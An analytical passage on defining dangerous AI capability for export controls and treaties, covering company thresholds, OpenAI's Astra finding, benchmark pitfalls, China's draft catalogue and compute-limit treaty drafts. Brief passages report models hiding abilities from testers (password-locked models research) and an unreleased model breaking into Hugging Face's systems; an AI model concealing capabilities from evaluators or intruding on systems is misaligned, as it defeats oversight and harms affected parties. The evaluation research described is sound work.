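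There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the kinds of skill tested, the scoring method and the pass mark. Examination boards publish all of these and keep only the question papers secret. If these were public, a developer could estimate whether its next model would qualify, and an outside laboratory could build a similar test and compare results. Independent checkers currently have no basis for agreeing or disagreeing with the NSA.

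### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish thresholds in policies that describe dangerous abilities and the safeguards each company intends to apply when a model reaches them. These policies are the most developed attempts to define a dangerous ability in words, but they are not control lists, because each company writes and applies its own policy and can rewrite it.

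Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's is the "High" level of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, as quoted in the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's is in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

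| Company | What the model must be able to do | Terms that need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | significantly, serious, catastrophic |
| OpenAI | give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them to create known threats | meaningful, novice |
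| Google DeepMind | give actors with low to medium resources an advantage that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | expected harm, severe |

An experiment can measure how much a model helps, but it cannot determine how much help counts as "significantly". In 2025 Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as much. Whether that is significant help depends on how many people would try, how good a plan has to be before it is dangerous, and how many would fail later in the laboratory, none of which the trial measured. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards without having decided that the model had reached the threshold.

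"Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could have done anyway, so the threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. In Anthropic's policy, a threshold for new kinds of biological weapon uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year matters because if the baseline were whatever is available today, a new model that only matched a dangerous model already on the internet would add nothing and would never meet the threshold.

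In Google DeepMind's previous version, from February 2025, the test was whether a model could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor". The newer wording replaces "significantly" with a quantity, expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The additional expected harm is 20 deaths a year. But nobody can measure either probability to within a factor of ten, so two careful analysts could still reach opposite conclusions.

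A numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, a definition the company clarified in April 2026 after readers commented on the wording. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a reader might think doubling the rate means multiplying the scale by 18. Under the clarified definition, it means making two years' progress in one, which multiplies the scale by 9 × 9 = 81.

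Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its policy relies on developers making a strong argument that their systems are safe, but Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument and would prefer outside bodies to judge. A licensing officer could not apply these definitions as written, because the officer would still have to decide which evaluations and arguments are good enough.

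### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework also has a higher level, "Critical". For cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The definition sets no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened".

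On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. After 25 days and further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. It released Astra with stronger safeguards.

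For those 25 days, it was undetermined whether Astra was above the threshold. With a molecule, that uncertainty lasts no longer than a laboratory takes to run a sample. A control list based on capability would need a rule for this interval, and OpenAI's conduct suggests treating the model as covered until tests show otherwise. US officials already do this with advanced chips, which they presume to be in the upper tier unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The presumption is safe, but testing takes time, and a competitor may get ahead during the delay.

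The company was revising the definition during the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite of its framework on 18 August, after the Astra finding and after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A company is right to improve its definitions as it learns, but if it can reword a threshold while testing a model against it, outsiders have no fixed threshold to check.

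### What a score depends on

A model's score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changing only the formatting of questions, such as spacing and punctuation, could shift the accuracy of one Meta model by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive to formatting. Tools also affect scores, and the Princeton scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on software faults almost tenfold without changing its weights.

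The number of attempts can matter as much. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that a DeepSeek model repaired 15.9 per cent of a set of software faults with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250. More compute can also raise a score. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles in December 2024, the model scored 75.7 per cent under the usual spending limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute.

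A rule that lists any model scoring "50 per cent on the test" is therefore incomplete, because the DeepSeek model would be on or off the list depending on how many attempts the rule allows. The drafter would have to specify the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the budget, much as the notes to the chip rule specify how to count operations. Fixing these conditions more closely will help two laboratories get the same result, but attackers do not have to follow the protocol, so the result may reveal less about what a determined user can get from the model.

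A benchmark also needs to measure consistency. Suppose a model answers 97 per cent of a test's questions correctly on a single try, but only 86 per cent correctly on every repeated try and every close variant of the question. A benchmark that counts single tries would report only the higher figure.

Which of the two figures a control list should use depends on the danger. An attacker who can check each attempt and try again needs only an occasional success, so the higher figure matters. An attack with 20 steps and no retries succeeds 54 per cent of the time if each step is 97 per cent reliable (0.97^20), but only 5 per cent of the time if each step is 86 per cent reliable. A modest gap on a test of single steps can therefore mean a tenfold difference in how often the whole attack succeeds.

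### Saturation and merged indices

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing good models from better ones, at which point testers call them saturated. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 had nearly equal scores, only a few points above GPT-4's. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a higher score near the top may reflect little more than agreement with a faulty answer key.

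Benchmark saturation is less damaging to a control list than to a ranking of models. If most new models pass a fixed hacking test, most new models can hack at that level, and the list should be long. But if officials want to concentrate on the few most dangerous models, they need a harder test, and a score of 60 on the new test has no obvious equivalent on the old one.

Capability indices are an attempt to solve this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. One of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rests on a formula of this form:

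expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. With a = 1, a model one unit above D would score 73 per cent, and a model two units above D would score 88 per cent. Researchers fit the values of C, D and a to all the known results. They can then compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided results from other models link the tests, and can extend the scale with a hard new benchmark when an old one saturates.

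The method gives each model a single number, C, which hides differences between subjects. If a coding benchmark and a biology benchmark are equally difficult, a model that scores 80 per cent on coding and 60 on biology gets the same C as a model with the scores reversed. A regulator worried about pathogens would want to know which model scored higher on biology. C can also change after a model's release, even though the weights have not changed, because every new result changes the fit.

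An index can also miss a difference between models on work that none of its benchmarks measures. Two models could tie on the index, yet one could average 82 per cent and the other 65 when experts grade them by hand on real research tasks. A general index may likewise include no test of the work involved in building a weapon.

### Presence and absence

A developer can't test a model before it exists, and forecasts help only partly because particular skills can improve suddenly. When OpenAI's tests pointed to Critical, Astra's weights already existed and OpenAI's staff were using them. A rule that takes effect only after a test result cannot protect the weights from theft before then. The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 comes even later, shortly before release.

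A success in testing is also much stronger evidence than a failure. One working exploit, which an independent engineer can run, proves that a model can produce exploits under the test conditions. But suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 0.3 per cent of its attempts. Testers who let it try 100 times have a 74 per cent chance (0.997^100) of seeing no success, while an attacker who lets it try 1,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one. A run of 100 failures shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below about 3 per cent, and only for the prompts and tools that the testers used.

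Models may also hide what they can do. Anthropic's policy mentions that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, simulated this problem by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability without the password. This is encouraging, but the method requires good examples, and testers may have none for a new kind of cyberattack.

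Evidence that a model belongs on a capability list can therefore be much stronger than evidence that it does not. For chemicals, the two kinds of evidence are about equally strong, because a laboratory that tests a cylinder for CFC-12 and finds none has good evidence that the cylinder contains none above a known detection limit.

### Batteries, margins, panels and triggers

Supporters of capability thresholds have several answers to these problems. One is to use a battery of different tests, which is harder to saturate or train against than a single test, but the drafter still has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose each of five tests has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model and a 90 per cent chance of flagging a dangerous one, and that their errors are independent. If a model is listed when any one test flags it, 23 per cent of harmless models will be listed.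 If all five tests have to flag it, only 59 per cent of dangerous models will be. In practice the errors will be related, since a weak scaffold lowers every score, so adding tests helps less than this calculation implies.

A safety margin sets the legal line below the level that officials fear. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" of this kind, which a model should reach before it gains the dangerous ability. Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could trigger milder versions of the safeguards for its automated-research threshold. Officials have to guess how wide the margin should be. If the danger begins at a 60 per cent success rate and they expect better tools to triple a model's score, they would draw the line at 20 per cent. The Princeton scaffold raised the score by far more than a factor of three, and a margin wide enough for that would cover many harmless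 models.

Expert panels can weigh evidence that scores don't capture, such as whether a novice would notice a model's mistakes. OpenAI relied partly on expert assessments when it decided that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. But experts disagree, and a panel's verdict is harder to repeat than a measurement. The verdict would be more useful to a control list if the panel's members came from outside the developer and the deciding agency, recorded their votes separately before discussing them, and published their reasons. A company could then contest the decision, which it cannot do when the NSA decides.

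The remaining option is to use compute to determine which models must be tested, and the test results to determine which are covered. The companies' first frameworks, from 2023 and 2024, worked this way. The companies planned new tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. A hundredfold increase would mean six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

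This combination gives early warning and a way to clear harmless models, and it is probably the most workable form of a capability threshold. However, it covers too little, because DeepSeek's R1 and small programs for designing molecules stay below a trigger of 10^25 operations. Governments could close part of this gap by also testing any model that performs surprisingly well for its compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest, though officials would have to find the model first.

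## China's draft export catalogue of October 2026

China's draft export catalogue combines a compute threshold, a capability test and a measure of model size. Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposed 40 additions to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

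Each proposed entry has a code, somewhat like a line in a chemical schedule. A final J, from the Chinese *jinzhi*, marks a prohibited technology, and a final X, from *xianzhi*, marks a restricted one, which needs a licence. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an online explainer, gives these details from the announcement's first annex:

| Code | Technology | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 266501J | Large models offered as a service | Trained on China's "core data" |
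| 266504X | Large models | Any one of: at least 10^26 operations in training; at least 2 trillion parameters; a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export |
| 266505X | Agents | 20-step tasks, 60 agents at once, or 200 tools |
| 266506X | AI chip design | 14 nanometres or below; advanced packaging |
| 266507X | Technology for computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerator cards (boards that carry AI chips) |

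According to the Chinese commentary *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), numerical limits spare companies from guessing what regulators want and let officials concentrate on real risks. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told 玉渊谭天 that some of the AI criteria had kept changing before publication to follow the industry, starting from a first version a few months earlier.

### Operations, parameters and rank

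A large model needs a licence if it meets any one of the three criteria in 266504X. The first criterion is 10^26 operations, the same figure used in US rules, and it raises the same disputes about what to count.

The number of parameters is much easier to establish. Anyone with the weights can count them and get the same answer. Quantization makes the file smaller but doesn't change the count. However, the count is a poor guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored almost the same on a broad exam as Meta's Llama model with 405 billion, and the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 came fairly close to R1 in mathematics despite being about a twentieth of its size.

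A developer can also get under the limit without losing much capability. It could remove a few little-used parts from a model of 2.05 trillion parameters, or offer two models of 1.2 trillion each, with ordinary software that sends each question to the more suitable one.

The compute and parameter limits can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V3. If the model uses every parameter for each token, training takes about

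6 × (2 × 10^12) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 operations,

and the model meets both criteria. If it activates only 50 billion parameters for each token, as models with V3's design do on a similar scale, training takes 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the compute limit. To reach 10^26 this second model would need more than 330 trillion tokens. The compute criterion therefore probably catches no Chinese model released so far.

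The other two criteria would have more effect. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, puts three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten. The ministry names no models, and Token Runner could not confirm which ones the list would cover.

The ranking criterion can cover capable models that compute thresholds miss. DeepSeek's R1 was far below both fixed limits, but it matched the leading reasoning model of a few months before, so a top-ten rule would probably have caught it in January 2025. Such a rule also doesn't require anyone to predict how fast training methods will improve.

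But "mainstream public evaluations" could mean many things. A model may rank sixth on a coding test and thirtieth on a medical one, and officials would have to decide whether one good result is enough. They would also have to decide whether a model tested at three settings takes up one place or three. Until they choose a leaderboard and a way of counting, two careful exporters could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. An unreleased model has no public rank. If a company sold its best model privately to a foreign buyer before any evaluator had seen it, none of the three criteria would apply unless the model was very large.

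### A hypothetical model on and off the list

A hypothetical model with 1.5 trillion parameters that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train is below both fixed limits, so only its rank can put it on the list. This example assumes that officials have settled on one leaderboard and that the final catalogue keeps the draft wording. The file containing the model's weights stays unchanged on a server in Hangzhou all year.

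| Date | Event | Rank | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer releases the model | 8 | Yes |
| 10 April | Rivals release four better models | 12 | No |
| 20 June | Two higher-ranked models go off the market and the leaderboard drops them | 10 | Yes |
| 5 September | The leaderboard replaces an old mathematics test with a harder coding test | 13 | No |

The June event is plausible, since Anthropic switched off two of its leading models for everyone in June 2026. A foreign buyer who needed a licence on 1 March could receive the same file without one on 11 April. The seller would only have to wait, and the releases that ended the licence requirement might all have come from American companies. It would be like CFC-11 leaving the ozone treaty's annex whenever ten gases more destructive than it came on the market.

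A ranking automatically drops technologies that are no longer advanced, which suits a country protecting a commercial or military lead. A ministry spokesperson, quoted in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), promised to remove such technologies from the catalogue. The spokesperson also gave preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control as reasons for the revision, and those purposes call for a fixed threshold of ability.

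One of the solar entries is easier to apply because its threshold doesn't depend on what competitors build. It restricts engineering technology for polysilicon, the raw material of most solar cells, if a single production line can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year.

### Agents

An agent is a model combined with software that lets it plan a task and carry it out in many steps. According to 荣, each row of the entry for agents combines a limit on scale with limits on performance. An agent that satisfies any one row is restricted.

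| Feature | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80 per cent accuracy in splitting; at least 90 per cent of subtasks succeed |
| Cooperation | At least 60 agents working at once | Takes at most twice as long as a single agent; at least 85 per cent consistency |
| Tools | At least 200 tools from other companies | Chooses the right tool at least 90 per cent of the time; at least 90 per cent success when combining three or more |

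The percentages depend heavily on the tasks. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of subtasks when it books flights may manage 40 per cent when it repairs software. An agent can also meet the limit and still fail most long jobs. With 90 per cent success at each step and no retries, it finishes only 12 per cent of 20-step jobs. A far more reliable agent that plans only 19 steps ahead would fall outside the row.

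The limits on scale depend partly on how the software is configured. A company could sell an edition that connects to at most 199 tools or runs at most 59 agents, and a customer with the source code could probably raise the cap in an afternoon. An agent can also cross the limit on success rate without any change by its own developer, for example if the supplier of the underlying model upgrades it and the rate rises from 88 to 91 per cent.

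The number of tools an agent can use doesn't indicate very well how dangerous it is. An office assistant may connect to 200 calendars, databases and payment services, while a program for attacking computers may need only five tools. 荣 expects that productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which are already commercial products, could need licences if the companies transfer them abroad. If agents keep improving, ordinary office software may exceed the limits within a year. Officials would then have to raise the limits or license routine sales, as US officials found with their old limits on computers.

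To qualify by a second route, an agent must plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least 10 agents at once, make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units, and beat more than 90 per cent of humans on a standard game benchmark. Software for a drone swarm might fit this description, and so might game-playing programs. 荣 mentions systems from NetEase and Tencent that outplay nearly all professionals. The finished games are not controlled, but the decision engine behind them may be. Whether a program meets the last condition also depends on which humans the tester compares it with, since most people have never played StarCraft II and would lose to a mediocre program.

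An agent that reaches the performance limits moves from the restricted to the prohibited list if it is specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Officials would have to learn the agent's purpose from contracts and customers, because the same software could also manage a warehouse.

### Chip designs and large clusters

China's draft covers the knowledge needed to design chips, whereas the US chip rule covers finished chips. The spokesperson said that products made with a listed technology are outside the controls, so a Chinese company could sell an AI processor abroad but would need a licence to sell its design. Controlling designs loses much of the advantage that chips have over models as controlled items, because a design is a set of files that an engineer can copy, send and revise.

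The technical limits are also loose. 荣 describes separate conditions for processors, flash memory and working memory, which include a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or finer, the ability to do floating-point arithmetic, and advanced packaging. Advanced packaging joins several dies side by side or in a stack, as in the 2.5D and 3D designs mentioned in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). *Nanfengchuang*'s writer considers the threshold rather low. Chipmakers introduced 14-nanometre processes more than a decade ago, and the number now names a manufacturing generation rather than a single dimension that an inspector could measure on the chip. It also doesn't indicate speed, which the American TPP formula at least captures.

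For clusters, the draft covers the technology that makes more than 10,000 accelerator cards work together, such as fast links between them and software that keeps a training run going when some of them fail. Cards are easy to count, but the count doesn't distinguish slow cards from fast ones. A cluster of 12,000 Nvidia H20s is over the limit with a combined TPP of about 28 million, while a cluster of 2,000 H100s is well under it with about 32 million. The software is harder to classify than the data centre because the same program may run on 9,000 cards in one place and 11,000 in another. In 荣's reading, a Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete plan for a 10,000-card centre to a customer in the Middle East.

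### Core data and malicious code

The entry for models trained on core data applies regardless of a model's ability or, as 玉渊谭天 confirms, its number of parameters. China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. A model trained on such data and offered as a service may not leave the country. A model trained on "important data", a lower grade, needs a licence.

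An inspector cannot reliably tell from the weights which documents a model learned from, so this criterion depends on the developer's records. It also sets no minimum share of the training data, so one classified survey among trillions of tokens would seem to be enough to meet it, whereas the ozone treaty counts only the listed part of a mixture. The classification of data can also change after training. If officials reclassify a collection of hospital records as core data next year, an old model that learned from them might become prohibited.

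The link to harm is strong if the fear is that foreigners will extract state secrets from a model, but weak for other dangers, since a model can learn to attack computers from public code alone.

Some entries describe a function instead. The draft prohibits exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restricts exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. These entries name the dangerous use directly and should stay relevant as the technology changes. But a general coding model can often find flaws too, and defenders need that ability as much as attackers do, so someone would have to decide when an ordinary programming assistant becomes a listed technology. The ministry claims precision for only "most" of the proposed entries.

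### What counts as an export

Even for a clearly listed model, the duty depends on how the model reaches the customer. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's answers for restricted models.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website, online software or an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model) | Not controlled |
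| As a lightweight version on their own devices | Not controlled |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad, with the model installed there | Controlled, but an automatic licence may apply |
| Installed locally for a foreign customer | Controlled |
| As newly published weights | Controlled, with an automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | Not controlled |

This is nearly the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which stopped foreigners from using two models at all. Beijing had considered something similar. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Because the draft leaves access open, a foreign laboratory could collect a restricted model's answers and use them for distillation. The ministry's answer refers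 only to restricted models, so it is unclear whether a model trained on core data may serve foreign users from a computer in China.

The treatment of published weights fits industrial policy better than safety. A developer that publishes its weights gets an automatic licence, while one that installs them for a single foreign bank has to apply for an ordinary licence. Among models with over 2 trillion parameters, 荣 expects the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to escape any real restriction, but expects the closed ERNIE 5.0 to face it.

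A transfer can also take place without any file crossing the border. Manus, an AI agent developed in China, became well known in spring 2025. Its company moved to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China blocked the purchase in April 2026. 荣 sees this case as an important reason for the new controls.

### Registration and MiniMax's filing

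Part of the scheme is already in force. Since 16 October exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports already under way. To register, the exporter reports the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price, but does not have to wait for a licence.

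Token Runner reports that the AI company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. 玉渊谭天 adds that DeepSeek has also registered, and that both companies went on to publish and license their models. Both companies could therefore apply the draft well enough to register. This is only weak evidence that the draft is precise, because a company in doubt can register anyway, whereas under the final rules a wrong guess could mean an illegal export.

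Companies that raised concerns about the early draft now mainly want clearer operating instructions, according to 玉渊谭天. On 28 October, Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's pages. Public comments closed on 15 November. The duty to register lasts until a final version takes effect.

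## Draft AI treaties

An export control restricts only what leaves a country, while a treaty on dangerous AI would also restrict what each government allows at home, and rivals would want to check that everyone was complying. No such treaty exists yet, but researchers and campaigners have written several drafts, most of which define the banned activity by training compute.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, present one of the most detailed draft treaties in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop general-purpose AI from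 becoming more capable, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

### Limits on training

The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must disclose all its code and data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.

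The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers cannot lower their total by switching to shorter numbers. If equivalence follows bit length, as it does in TPP, 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers count as 1.2 × 10^24 and break the ban. The same number of operations on 8-bit numbers still counts as 6 × 10^23, even though the 16-bit equivalent is half that.

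A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The paper estimates that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them with public weights. Nobody could stop people from running these models, so the limit is meant to prevent large modifications instead. This makes the date of training part of the definition. A developer who finished a 10^26 FLOP model the day before the agreement took effect could keep using it, but training an identical model a month later would violate the agreement.

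The limit on further training would have blocked the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1, which took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP if it made up a fifth of R1's total training compute. But fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers took only about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would not have needed permission. The draft has no rule for adding up successive runs, so a developer could fine-tune an old model a hundred times with 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time, for a total of 9 × 10^23, without needing an inspector's approval.

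Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a possible technical remedy in which a secure processor beside each chip would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result. The receipt would record the computation used to produce that result, so the running total of computation would carry over with the weights from one run to the next. The hardware would take several years to develop.

### Why the ban is below existing models

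DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, or knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. They choose a low compute limit because they argue that one set too high could be catastrophic, and because they want a buffer against better training methods.

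The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. It capped the size of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of them. The comparison is only partly apt, because the navies lost those ships, while the AI models above the limit would stay in use.

The case for 10^24 FLOP depends heavily on how likely the reader thinks extinction is. Someone who considers it very unlikely will give more weight to the medicines and tools that larger models might have produced. The draft limits this loss by letting its technical body exempt activities that the body considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP. The legal status of a training run would then depend on its purpose, as with the ozone treaty's feedstock exemption. Many of the draft's numbers are its authors' best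 guesses, and they expect many of those to need further study.

### Sixteen H100s and the undefined AI chip

To prevent secret training runs, the draft requires governments to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Under favourable conditions, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which makes it impractical to break the ban with an unregistered cluster.

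A cluster exceeds the limit if its chips have a combined TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The memory limit makes a large difference for chips like Nvidia's H20, which has a low TPP but 96 gigabytes of memory. It would take 107 H20s to exceed the TPP limit but only 14 to exceed the memory limit. The November 2026 US rule on remote access uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, about 47 times the cluster TPP limit.

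An inspector could easily do this arithmetic but would first have to know which chips to include. The draft defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations", adds that other hardware may count if owners can effectively repurpose it, and leaves a more precise definition to an annex. Its authors concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips and say they rely on a cluster's total capacity instead, but that total still depends on which chips count. An internet café with 50 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards has a higher combined TPP than 16 H100s, and chips in the same place count as a cluster even if no cable connects them. Whether the café has to register depends on the unwritten annex. Other annexes would have to specify which factories make AI chips and which manufacturing equipment the treaty covers.

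Governments would also have to find undeclared clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that most facilities with 10,000 H100s are detectable, mainly because satellites can see their unusually large cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The paper cautions that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips. When a factory secretly makes CFC-11, some of the gas eventually reaches the atmosphere, where instruments can measure it, but a small hidden cluster leaves no comparable trace.

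### From 10^24 to 10^27

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give compute thresholds. These four are the drafts by Scher's and Al Ramiah's groups, the plan *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and the essay *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2023, revised 2025).

| Draft | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed (operations per second) |
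|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^17, ban above 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^18, ban above 10^20 |

The second row is less definite than it looks because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a figure that proposals often use for an initial ceiling, above which a developer faces more scrutiny.

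Much of the thousandfold spread comes from a difference in aims. The strictest draft, by Scher's group, is meant to stop progress at about its present level. The two drafts with a ban at 10^27 FLOP let developers work under supervision in a wide band below that limit. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs in 2025, could go ahead with a licence under *A Narrow Path* but is a hundred times the limit in the strictest draft.

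The same person can also propose very different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, including two from 2023 by Miotti and Akash Wasil. One would have regulated models above 10^21 FLOP, and the other would have let only an international consortium develop models above 10^24. Miotti's later plan would let licensed developers go a thousand times higher. By then, developers had built many models above the older limits, though nobody had found that models of that size were safe.

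Assumptions about algorithmic efficiency can produce an equally large gap. If methods improve tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls a thousandfold in three years. If they improve threefold a year, the same fall takes a little over six years. Two drafters who agree exactly on which ability is dangerous could therefore still choose compute limits of 10^27 and 10^24, if one sets the limit for the day of signature and the other for several years later.

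The numbers also measure slightly different things. Aguirre's total, defined on the website Keep the Future Human, includes data preparation and any earlier AI computation that contributed to the data, traced back until a human has significantly changed the material. If a developer spends 10^24 FLOP training a small model on the unedited answers of a 10^27 FLOP model, the small model's total is above 10^27. The definition by Scher's group does not mention the compute used to generate training data, so the same model might count as 10^24. Aguirre's rule covers such distillation more thoroughly than any law now in force, but an inspector would have to know the history of every text in the training data and decide which human edits were significant.

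A higher limit is much easier to enforce. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month but would need about 80 years to reach 10^27. Breaking the higher limit within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, and the facility or facilities housing them would be hard to hide. The strictest draft leaves the widest margin of safety but is the easiest for a country to violate in secret.

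### A threshold that triggers audits

Scholefield and colleagues avoid some of this dispute by attaching a milder consequence to the threshold. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a developer whose model passes a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of the model, its security and its management. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, Japan and several other countries, would examine the model periodically during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure development paused.

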